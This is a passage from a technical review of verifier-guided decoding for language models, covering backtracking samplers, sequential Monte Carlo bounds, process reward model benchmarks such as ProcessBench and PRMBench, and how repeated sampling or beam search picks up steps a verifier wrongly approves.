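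On one of these prompts, the step-by-step sampler most often made its first error at the 4th, 5th, 6th or 8th of 17 positions, and the average verifier score dropped soon afterwards. The verifier could thus detect early mistakes well before the end of the string, when going back can help.

In the Python task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for the same kind of function as in Botta and colleagues' experiment. The researchers compared 1,000 correct outputs from each method with the target. VGB matched the distribution of list lengths more closely, with an error of 69.8 compared with 92.2. The two methods were about equal on the types of objects in the lists and on the share of distinct outputs. VGB was more accurate than step-by-step sampling when the value model's input was an average over all the tokens so far, but not when the input came from the last token alone.

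The walk can also help without a trained verifier. Qwen2.5-0.5B was asked to write a sentence without the letter e, and it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 tries. The usual solution is to forbid any token that contains an e, but this leads to dead ends, and one such sentence includes the word "hamburgars". VGB instead gave prefixes without an e a score of α^(tokens remaining) and all others a score of 0. With this score, when VGB moves, it backtracks with probability α/(α + q), where q is the chance that the generator's next token avoids the letter. With α = 0.3, that probability is 25% when q is 0.9 and 86% when q is 0.05. For values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent on average than those written with forbidden tokens, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability.

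The program in these experiments stops as soon as the walk reaches a finished solution, whereas the algorithm in the theorems runs for a fixed number of rounds. The program also leaves out the pauses and, when there are too many possible tokens to list, samples 32 candidates and weights those. These changes save time, but the balance argument above applies only to a walk that runs long enough, and the first finished solution may be one that is easy to reach. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the output, but they did not measure by how much. The experiments therefore show that random backtracking can improve on step-by-step sampling, but they do not show that the guarantees hold in practice.

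### Many prefixes in parallel

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects errors by carrying many prefixes forward at once. At each step, the generator extends every prefix, and the method weights each one by its new score divided by its previous score. It then draws a new set of the same size, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. Suppose four prefixes all scored 0.5 before the latest step and now score 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Their weights are 0.2, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, which are also the average numbers of copies each will have in the next set. The weakest prefix usually disappears and the strongest is usually duplicated. Like beam search, the method backtracks only by replacing one prefix with another, but because it draws at random, a low-scoring prefix can survive.

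Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove how many prefixes this takes when the scores are approximate. Their measure of quality is the Bellman error, which compares a prefix's score with the average score of its possible next steps. Exact values make the two equal. If they always agree within a factor of 1 + ε, and no step changes the score by more than a factor of L, then the following number of prefixes brings the output within a distance δ of the target for a solution of T steps:

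N = L⁶ × T × (1 + ε)^(6(T − 1)) / (2δ)

The important term is the power of 1 + ε. If ε is at most about 1/T, this power stays below a constant for any solution length, and the total computation grows only as T². If ε stays fixed while T grows, the required computation grows exponentially. Zhu and Lu also prove that any sampling method needs time of order (1 + ε)^(2T/3) in the worst case, so some exponential growth is unavoidable. For ε = 0.1, this expression is about 4 at 20 steps, 570 at 100 steps and 330,000 at 200 steps. If the only guarantee is that scores never jump by more than a factor of L, the lower bound is L^(2T/3).

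The formula gives a sufficient but very conservative value of N. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, L = 2 and δ = 0.1, it gives about 12 million prefixes. It is much more useful for showing how the amount of computation depends on length and score quality than for choosing N.

The Bellman error compares each score with the average of the next scores, whereas Rohatgi and colleagues' first theorem compares each score with the true value. If the Bellman error is at most 1/T and finished solutions have their true rewards, every score lies within a factor of e, about 2.7, of the true value, so that theorem applies too. But scores close to their true values can still have a large Bellman error. In the second failure example, the late scores are always within a factor of two of their true values but differ from the average of the next scores by a factor of up to 1.86 at every step. VGB's guarantee covers these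 scores at any length, while the bound for sequential Monte Carlo grows exponentially with length.

Zhu and Lu also analyse step-by-step sampling with a single prefix. With T steps and a Bellman error of ε, its distance from the target is at most 2Tε, or 0.4 for 20 steps and an error of 0.01. To remove the remaining error, they add an accept-or-reject test at the end. The method writes a complete solution step by step and records how strongly the intermediate scores favoured it. It then writes another from the beginning, which replaces the first with a probability that depends on both solutions' rewards and records. A new solution is less likely to be accepted if the scores favoured it more than its reward justifies.

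When the Bellman error is of order 1/T, this method takes on the order of L × T³ computation, the same order as VGB. Each new attempt starts from the empty prefix, so in this setting the theory shows no advantage to returning to a point partway through the solution. The method also doesn't require knowing L or ε in advance, whereas VGB does when there are too many possible next steps to list.

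## How reliable step scores are on unfamiliar steps

The guarantees in the previous section depend on how accurate the scores are, and a trained verifier is most likely to be wrong on steps unlike those in its training data. A step can be unfamiliar because it comes from a new subject, such as medicine instead of mathematics, a problem harder than any in the training data, a generator with a different style, or a longer solution. Backtracking can also produce unfamiliar steps. After a rejection, the next step may come from a larger model, come from the same generator at a higher temperature, or be written after a note about a failed attempt. Verifiers are usually trained on solutions that one model wrote straight through, which contain few steps of this kind.

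### Scores early in a solution

Cinquin and colleagues tested how well step scores predict the final result. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each problem in 23 math problem sets, splitting the solutions into steps at blank lines. They then scored each step with the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. The PRM was trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, so the other 21 sets were new to it.

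The researchers measured the correlation between a step's score and whether the solution reached the right answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was lower on the new problem sets than on GSM8K and MATH for steps near the end, but similarly low for both groups about 30 steps from the end.

Some of the drop in correlation at earlier steps is unavoidable, because the generator can still make a mistake later. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each right with probability 0.97, and any mistake leads to a wrong answer. A perfect correctness score has a correlation of 1 with the result after step 20, but only 0.65 after step 10. The measured correlation fell proportionally less, from 0.5 to 0.37, so the drop doesn't show that the PRM judges early steps worse. Later mistakes can't explain much of the low correlation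 near the end, because few steps remain. The figures also mix the effects of length and difficulty. The average solution had 9.7 steps, so only the longer ones have a score ten steps from the end, and those are probably attempts at harder problems.

To save much work, a trigger must act on these weak early scores. The next table shows roughly what the two correlations mean for such a trigger. It assumes that half of the solutions end correctly, and that the scores of good prefixes (those whose solutions end correctly) and bad prefixes follow normal distributions with equal spread.

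| Good prefixes rejected | Bad prefixes caught, near the end | Bad prefixes caught, ten steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 20% |
| 20% | 62% | 48% |

Waiting provides better evidence for deciding whether to backtrack, but it means discarding more steps when the solution is bad. Low scores along the way still provide some information. In the same experiments, the lowest step score in a solution correlated slightly more strongly with correctness overall (0.575) than the last score did (0.557).

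The results also varied widely between problem sets. These are the correlations for the last score.

| Problem set | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|
| MATH (in the training data) | 0.71 |
| GSM8K (in the training data) | 0.56 |
| SVAMP, simple word problems | 0.70 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.57 |
| MMLU STEM, science questions | 0.36 |
| AQuA, algebra word problems | 0.31 |
| CARP, algebra problems | 0.14 |

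The unweighted average correlation is 0.63 for the two training sets and 0.47 for the other 21, but six of those 21 exceed GSM8K. Whether a problem set is in the training data is therefore only a rough guide to how well the scores will work. The correlation also depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and the CARP figure may partly reflect faulty reference answers. On 37% of the CARP problems, none of the eight solutions matched the reference, and choosing among the solutions made almost no difference to accuracy.

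The study used one generator and one PRM, both from the Qwen team. The Qwen team's PRM still had the best overall score for finding errors in a 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, so the study's PRM wasn't unusually weak.

### Finding the first wrong step

That comparison used the benchmark from *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), on which the Qwen team also compared sources of step labels. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first wrong step or judged the solution correct. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three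 agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

The score is the F1 mentioned earlier, which is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier locates the error at exactly the right step, and the share of error-free solutions it accepts. The harmonic mean falls below the ordinary average when the two accuracies differ, so a verifier that accepts 90% of error-free solutions but locates only 20% of the errors scores about 33, although its two accuracies average 55%.

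| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork, 7B PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen, 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
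| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every verifier in the table does worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but the PRMs trained with automatic labels drop furthest. Skywork's PRM beats the one trained on human labels on GSM8K but scores less than half as much on the two hardest sets. Part of that drop may come from its threshold, which the researchers chose to maximise F1 on GSM8K. As the calibration results showed, a threshold that suits easy problems may be far too lenient on hard ones. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* similarly selects one setting on the MATH part and uses it on all four parts.

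These verifiers date from 2024, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since. The table still shows how much worse a PRM small enough to run after every step performs on harder problems.

In GSM8K and MATH, a large share of first errors occur in the first four steps. In OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, many occur between steps two and six. A backtracking trigger therefore has to catch many errors early, when the score is a weak predictor of how the solution will end.

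### Recognising different kinds of error

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) made *PRMBench*, a test that distinguishes between kinds of error, which ProcessBench does not. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to include a specified type of flaw. The test has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found more than 92% of the changes valid.

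The nine types fall into three groups. Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning. Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules used where they don't apply, and mistakes stated with great confidence. Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements, plus a third type that contains no errors and tests whether the verifier accepts different correct solutions to the same problem.

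The overall score combines the F1 for wrong steps with the F1 for correct steps. Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, so the score is useful for ranking verifiers but is not an error rate. People scored 83.8. The best models, o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, and the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 68.2. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0, below the 50 expected from random guessing.

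The 14 PRMs averaged 60.0 on soundness and 51.7 on simplicity. The lower simplicity score may not matter for deciding when to backtrack, since a redundant step doesn't make the answer wrong. Missing conditions do matter, and the PRMs averaged 54.4 on those. They averaged 95.3 on test cases with no errors, because many of them approve nearly every step.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
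|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval, 7B PRM | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| RLHFlow, 8B PRM | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, prompted | 89.0% | 49.8% |

If used to trigger backtracking, the two PRMs would miss about four out of five wrong steps. GPT-4o would catch more than half, but it would also reject 17% of correct steps. If false rejections were independent, GPT-4o would interrupt 91% of flawless 13-step solutions, which is about the average length in PRMBench, and ReasonEval would interrupt 45%. Skywork's 7B PRM erred toward rejection, accepting only 30.1% of correct steps, but the paper gives two very different overall scores for that model, 65.1 and 36.2, so the 30.1% figure is doubtful.

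Song and colleagues also found that PRMs such as ReasonEval and Math-Shepherd recognised errors better when they came later in the solution. The commercial models did about equally well at every position. This is separate evidence that small PRMs are weak on early steps. Later mistakes can't explain the weakness here, because the test measures only whether a model can tell that the step itself is wrong.

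As in the Qwen team's comparison of step labels, a PRM's accuracy in choosing among finished solutions was a poor guide to how well it detected errors. Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to choose the best of eight solutions to MATH and OlympiadBench problems. The PRMs' ranking by accuracy was unrelated to their ranking on PRMBench (rank correlation −0.05). Math-Shepherd's PRM scored worse than random guessing on PRMBench but was slightly more accurate at choosing solutions than the Qwen team's 7B PRM (74.3% compared with 73.4%). The accuracies were also too close together to separate good PRMs from bad ones clearly.

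PRMBench's solutions come from PRM800K, which gives PRMs trained on that dataset an unfair advantage, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such models from its comparison. The errors inserted into PRMBench's solutions may also be easier or harder to spot than those a generator makes by itself. Both benchmarks remain standard tests, and *GPRM* (2026) uses them together.

### Why scores fail on another generator's steps

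Monte Carlo labels depend on the completer's ability. Suppose a 7B model can correctly finish a solution from some prefix 30% of the time, while a 72B model can do so 90% of the time. A PRM trained on the 7B model's continuations learns to score this prefix near 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, it would reject the step even though the 72B model usually succeeds from there. Zheng and colleagues cite this dependence as one of two likely reasons why PRMs trained on automatic labels have weak results.

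Their other reason is that a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. The table shows how often this happened in the ProcessBench solutions.

| Problem set | Right answers reached through at least one wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

Labeling a step correct because its continuations succeed will mark more faulty steps as correct as the problems get harder. Adding harder problems to the training data doesn't solve this unless the labels come from another source.

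A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels may separate right steps from wrong ones poorly even on familiar problems. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compared the scores such a PRM gave to ProcessBench steps before the first error with those it gave to later steps, and the two distributions were almost the same. Some overlap was inevitable because the comparison counts every step after the first error as wrong, including sound deductions from a false premise. The paper's own method, which labels a step by how far it moves a model toward the known answer, increased the distance between the distributions by about 80%. It also detected errors better, both on the kinds of problems used in training and on others.

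Verifiers also make errors because generators divide their solutions into steps differently. Most methods treat a blank line as the end of a step. When building ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that some generators put blank lines between fragments of a single thought, while others wrote long paragraphs with several operations in each. They had a 72B Qwen model insert new breaks so that each step was complete before people marked the errors. A method that backtracks during generation has to score the steps as the generator writes them, so ProcessBench results may overstate how well the same verifier would work there. Splitting the same reasoning into more steps also produces more false alarms, so the verifier will interrupt it more often.

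None of these tests measures scores after backtracking. Each ProcessBench solution comes from a single generator, but methods that use a larger model to replace rejected steps produce solutions written by two models. The change in style may or may not make a PRM less accurate. Comparing its accuracy on mixed and single-model solutions to the same problems would show whether it does.

A PRM can sometimes transfer to new generators. *GeoSolver* (2026) trained a PRM on questions about satellite and aerial images, with solutions that included deliberately inserted false details, then used it to guide three general-purpose vision-language models that had played no part in its training. The paper concludes that the PRM had learned more than the patterns of its own generator. The subject was the same throughout, so the result doesn't show how well the scores would hold up on other topics.

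### Tests in other subjects

Tyen and colleagues' classifiers showed that an error finder can do badly on a type of task left out of its training. *VersaPRM* (2025) tested PRMs trained on mathematics, including those from the Qwen team and Math-Shepherd, on college-level multiple-choice questions. The questions cover 14 subjects, including law, health, chemistry and computer science, with 150 questions per subject, minus 41 duplicates. The test has no step labels, so it can measure how well a PRM chooses among solutions but not whether it finds the step that went wrong.

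In medicine, Wang and colleagues, whose PRO method looks for the origin of an error, used 450 solutions. Half were unmodified and half had an error inserted at a known position. Inserting the errors makes the labels exact and easy to produce, but a verifier that recognises an artificial change might still miss a plausible clinical mistake.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) covers open-ended problems at the frontier of mathematics that often have no final answer to check. GPT-5 was the best verifier tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly as good at judging single steps but worse at locating the first error. Smaller models such as gpt-oss-20B also judged steps well but had trouble locating errors. The stronger models did better when they judged every step and a program picked the first one marked wrong than when they named the first error directly. Judging every step first could make weaker models do worse.

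*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that the strongest PRMs tested on *Hard2Verify* reached a balanced F1 of only 0.35 to 0.60 on single steps. It also uses DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 solutions in science, coding and general reasoning that are much longer than those in ProcessBench.

Other benchmarks cover images and agents, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). One for agents that use websites draws on 40,000 pairs of steps, each with a better and a worse step. *GPRM* tests whether verifiers can find the first critical error in agents' records of household tasks, online shopping and research questions. On *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, larger models were generally better verifiers. PRMs trained to imitate labelled verdicts tended to overfit to their training data, while those trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good verdicts,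 generalized better to new data.

### Better training data

Human labelling gives the most dependable improvement in these results. The 7B Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K had labels only for MATH problems, excluding those that also appear in ProcessBench, yet it scored 44.3 on Omni-MATH. The best PRM with automatic labels in the 2024 comparison scored 23.8. But labelling each new subject requires people who know it.

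*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labels steps by having a language model check them repeatedly without knowing the right answer. A 14B Qwen model writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A 32B model then checks every solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step becomes its label. *ScalePRM* trains a 14B PRM on the checks that match the majority. These are the PRM's average ProcessBench scores with labels from different procedures.

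| Source of labels | 32B checker | 14B checker |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 61.8 |
| Majority of 16 checks, step by step | 67.5 | 65.1 |
| One check with the right answer provided | 66.4 | – |

Sixteen checks without the reference answer worked slightly better than one check with it. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the answer, which they say leads the checker to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and to reject sound steps when it is wrong. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The majority verdict matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

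The method requires 16 checks per solution, but only during training. All the problems were mathematical, so the results don't show that it works for law or medicine. It needs no answer key, which removes one obstacle to using it in those fields, but if the checking model has a mistaken idea about a subject, all 16 checks may repeat the mistake.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, go further and use no verdicts written by a model either. They insert a plus or a minus sign after each step and measure the probability that a language model gives to each sign. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of a plus, the score for a first error at step j is

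log p₁ + … + log p₍ⱼ₋₁₎ + log(1 − pⱼ)

Suppose the steps of a three-step solution have plus probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The probability that the first error occurs at step 1 is 0.1, at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108. The probability of no error is 0.252. Step 2 is therefore the most likely to contain the first error.

To make these judgements more reliable, the method scores several solutions together in one text, so each serves as an example for the next. It then trains a PRM to prefer the error positions with the highest joint score. The training solutions come from PRM800K, without their labels. The table compares the trained PRM with the same 14B model judging each solution alone.

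| Problem set | Model judging alone | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The gain was about 13 points on the harder sets and 8 to 10 on the easier ones. The average of 48.4 is still well below the 56.5 of the smaller PRM trained on human labels, which started from a model specialised in mathematics. But in choosing the best of eight solutions, the unsupervised PRM scored 60.1%, about the same as the 60.0% of a PRM trained in the same way on the human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues take this as evidence that a PRM doesn't have to locate errors precisely to be useful. They did not test explicit backtracking, where the location matters more.

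## How repeated sampling selects steps the verifier wrongly approves

A verifier with a missed-error rate of 10% approves one in ten wrong steps. Resampling after each rejection gives the generator many chances to write a wrong step that the verifier approves, so much more than 10% of the steps the method keeps can be wrong.

### Accepting the first step that passes

Suppose a fresh step is right with probability q, independently of earlier tries. The verifier passes right steps with probability 0.9 and wrong ones with probability 0.1, and the loop resamples until something passes. On each try, a right step passes with probability 0.9q and a wrong one with probability 0.1(1 − q). The average number of tries is 1 divided by the sum of these two, and the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

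0.1(1 − q) / [0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)]

| Chance that a fresh step is right | Average tries | Accepted steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 1% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 10% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 21% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 5% | 7.1 | 68% |
| 1% | 9.3 | 92% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, so a pass always multiplies the odds that a step is right by 0.9/0.1, or nine. At q = 0.3, odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7. At q = 0.05, odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, so even after a pass the step is probably wrong. The filter still helps, since it raises the chance of a right step from 5% to 32%, but the steps it approves are least reliable where the generator is least accurate.

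Suppose a 20-step solution has 19 easy steps, each of which the generator gets right 97% of the time, and one hard step, which it gets right 5% of the time. Without a verifier, the whole solution is right 2.8% of the time. Resampling each step until the verifier approves it raises that to 30%. The 19 easy steps are then all right 94% of the time, so almost all the remaining failures come from the hard step.

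Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same limit for whole solutions. If a is the chance that a sample is right and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all, then the chance of ending with a right one after at most N tries is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

As N grows, the chance of getting a right step rises toward a/s, the share of passing samples that are right, but never exceeds it. At q = 0.05, a cap of eight tries gives a right step 23% of the time and a wrong one 48% of the time; otherwise, nothing passes. Removing the cap raises the chance of a right step only to 32%.

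Many real verifiers are more lenient than this invented one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that a language model used as a verifier on MATH-500 accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also reports that AceMath-7B-RM, an outcome reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones, in a test whose wrong solutions were artificial corruptions. Iyengar measured the same two rates for a judge drawn at random from eight language models. The table applies the formula to these rates and to GPT-4o's results on PRMBench, which are the only ones for single steps.

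| Verifier | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Wrong among accepted, q = 0.3 | Wrong among accepted, q = 0.05 | Average tries, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 7% | 38% | 20 |
| Invented example | 90% | 10% | 21% | 68% | 7 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 48% | 88% | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o, PRMBench steps | 82.9% | 41.8% | 54% | 91% | 2.3 |
| Random judge, MATH-500 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 56% | 91% | 1.9 |

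The strictest verifier does best even though it rejects two right solutions in five. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same point: when many candidates are available, a verifier can miss some correct ones as long as its approvals are reliable. But a strict verifier needs more tries, and it can make results worse when there are too few. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar found that an agent with a single attempt solved 32.5% of the tasks without a verifier and 25.1% with a threshold of 0.5, because a rejected patch had no replacement. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

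The acceptance rate for wrong solutions also depends on which model writes them, because better generators make subtler mistakes. On the HumanEval programming problems, where a fuller set of tests identified the correct programs, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Similarly, on MATH-500, 16 of 19 reward models passed the wrong answers of a 70B Llama model more often than those of an 8B one. This difference between generators disappeared when Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed. Methods that let a larger model rewrite rejected steps may therefore need a separate threshold for the rewritten ones.

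### What failed tries reveal

In practice q is unknown, but a run of rejections is evidence that it is low. Suppose a fresh step is right 70% of the time at half of all return points and 5% of the time at the other half, and the pass rates are still 0.9 and 0.1.

| Try on which a step first passes | Chance that the accepted step is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 5 | 61% |

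When the model backtracks to an easy point, a resampled step usually passes on the first try, so steps that pass only after several rejections come mostly from hard points. A passing score after several rejections is therefore weaker evidence that the step is correct than the same score on the first try.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in whole solutions. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and a program accepted those with the expected final answer. Mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group each came from.

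| When the sampling first produced an accepted solution | Accepted solutions that people judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Within two tries | 28% |
| On the third or fourth try | 35% |
| On the fifth to eighth try | 49% |

The program checked only the final answer, so solutions with unsound reasoning could pass by luck, and a PRM might catch some of those. The groups also exclude problems on which every early solution passed, so the 28% is not a rate for easy problems in general. Rao and colleagues were studying how to choose training data, but the trend matches the calculation. It supports going back further after repeated failures, since a cap on tries stops the loop before most of what it accepts is wrong.

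At q = 0.05, requiring a step to pass the verifier twice would cut the share of accepted steps that are wrong from 68% to 19% if the verifier's errors were independent between checks. If the verifier makes the same mistake every time it checks the same step, the share stays at 68%.

In Iyengar's data on judges, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500 were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority vote of nine random calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, and final accuracy barely changed. But on the GPQA science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 points when the generator wrote 64 solutions. Repeated checks therefore help only where the judges disagree about the wrong answers.

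### Picking the highest score

Beam search and best-of-N keep the best-scoring candidates in a pool instead of the first one to pass. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that this increasingly favours wrong candidates as the pool grows.

In their model, a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. One of the n candidates is right, and its true quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. The right candidate has one error, which averages zero, while the highest-scoring wrong candidate has the largest of n − 1 errors.

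To estimate how lucky that is, consider that a normal error exceeds tσ with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). Among n − 1 wrong candidates, about (n − 1)e^(−t²/2) do so. This number falls to one when t = √(2 log(n − 1)), so the best wrong candidate gains about

σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Dalal and colleagues call this gain the overestimation bias. It equals the quality gap Δ when the pool contains

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

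candidates, and they predict that search stops helping beyond that point. In their beam search, a width of k means that each of k prefixes gets k continuations, so the pool has k² candidates and the largest useful width is the square root of n, rounded down.

| Quality gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Largest useful pool | Largest useful beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
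| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Because the limit depends on the square of Δ/σ in an exponent, a modest improvement in the verifier justifies a much wider search.

### Does the limit follow from the assumptions?

The formula is more useful for describing how the bias grows than for finding the point where search becomes harmful, partly because it overestimates the bias. For 15 wrong candidates, it gives a bias of 2.33σ, but the true average of the highest of 15 normal errors is 1.74σ, so the limits in the table are too low.

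The larger problem is that the limit doesn't show when selection becomes worse than a random pick. Beyond it, the best wrong candidate outscores the right one on average, but under these assumptions the top-scoring candidate is still more likely to be right than a random pick from the same pool, whatever the pool's size. With Δ = σ and a pool of 16, the right candidate gets the top score 26% of the time, whereas a random pick would find it 6% of the time.

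The assumption that only one candidate is right is also artificial. If each sample is right with probability q, a larger pool contains more right candidates as well as more wrong ones. By Iyengar's formula for top-score selection, with q = 0.3 and Δ = σ, the chance of picking a right candidate is 30% with one sample, 41% with two and about 70% with 16, and it keeps rising. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that one right candidate is the hardest case for search and describe their limit as conservative. They also note that beam search loses the right prefix only if at least k wrong ones outscore it.

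The verifier's errors are also unlikely to be normally distributed and independent. A PRM's scores lie between 0 and 1, so its errors can't keep growing as more candidates are sampled. Candidates that continue from the same prefix share its text, so the verifier may misjudge them all in the same way. An error that shifts all their scores equally doesn't change their ranking, so the harm comes from errors that favour one kind of wrong step.

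Under that condition, a larger pool reduces accuracy. Iyengar proves that, as the pool grows, the success rate of top-score selection approaches the share of right candidates among those with the very highest scores. That share is 100% when the scores of right and wrong steps have equal normal noise, but it can be zero when the verifier badly overrates some rare kind of wrong step. Suppose 30% of fresh steps are right, 69% are wrong and score low, and 1% are wrong but score above every right step.

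| Candidates in the pool | Chance that the top-scoring step is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

As the pool grows, accuracy first rises because the pool is more likely to contain a right step, then falls because the overrated step becomes almost certain to appear. In this example, a loop that accepts the first step scoring above a suitable threshold would be right 97% of the time, however many tries it needed, because it doesn't look for the highest score. VGB doesn't always choose the highest-scoring step either, because it samples steps in proportion to their scores.

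The better selection rule therefore depends on the verifier. Choosing the top score from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers, gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500 in Iyengar's tests, while selection by the judges gave about 81%. On GPQA, the same rule reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

### The beam-search experiment

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths of one to four on MR-BEN, a benchmark of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Three generators with 7 to 8 billion parameters wrote the solutions. One set of runs judged each prefix by the Math-Shepherd PRM's score for its latest step. The other favored the prefix with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the generator's own probabilities. At width one, the method samples one solution.

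| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% | +8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% | −5.4 |
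| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% | −3.9 |

With the PRM, all three generators did best at width four, and the weakest gained most. With perplexity, widening the search did not help, and two generators got worse. The standard errors are large (1.3 and 3.4 points at the two widths compared for Llama with perplexity), so these losses are less certain than the gains with the PRM.

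These results fit the theory but don't test its formula. The experiment didn't measure Δ or σ, so the predicted limits come from the same accuracy figures they are meant to explain. No PRM run reached a width at which accuracy began to fall without recovering, and running one subject with one random seed at width four already took about a week on one GPU. Even without random noise, perplexity may do badly because it rewards predictable text, and a common mistake can be more predictable than an unusual correct step.

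Competing candidates can have nearly equal scores. On one biology question with 12 candidates, the search gave the best score, −3.0405, to a prefix that led to the wrong answer and rejected one scoring −3.0496 that led to the right answer. In 44% of the 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1. Dalal and colleagues also list cases in which the wider search chose a higher-scoring but wrong solution. Those cases alone are weak evidence, since a wider search also finds higher scores on questions it gets right.

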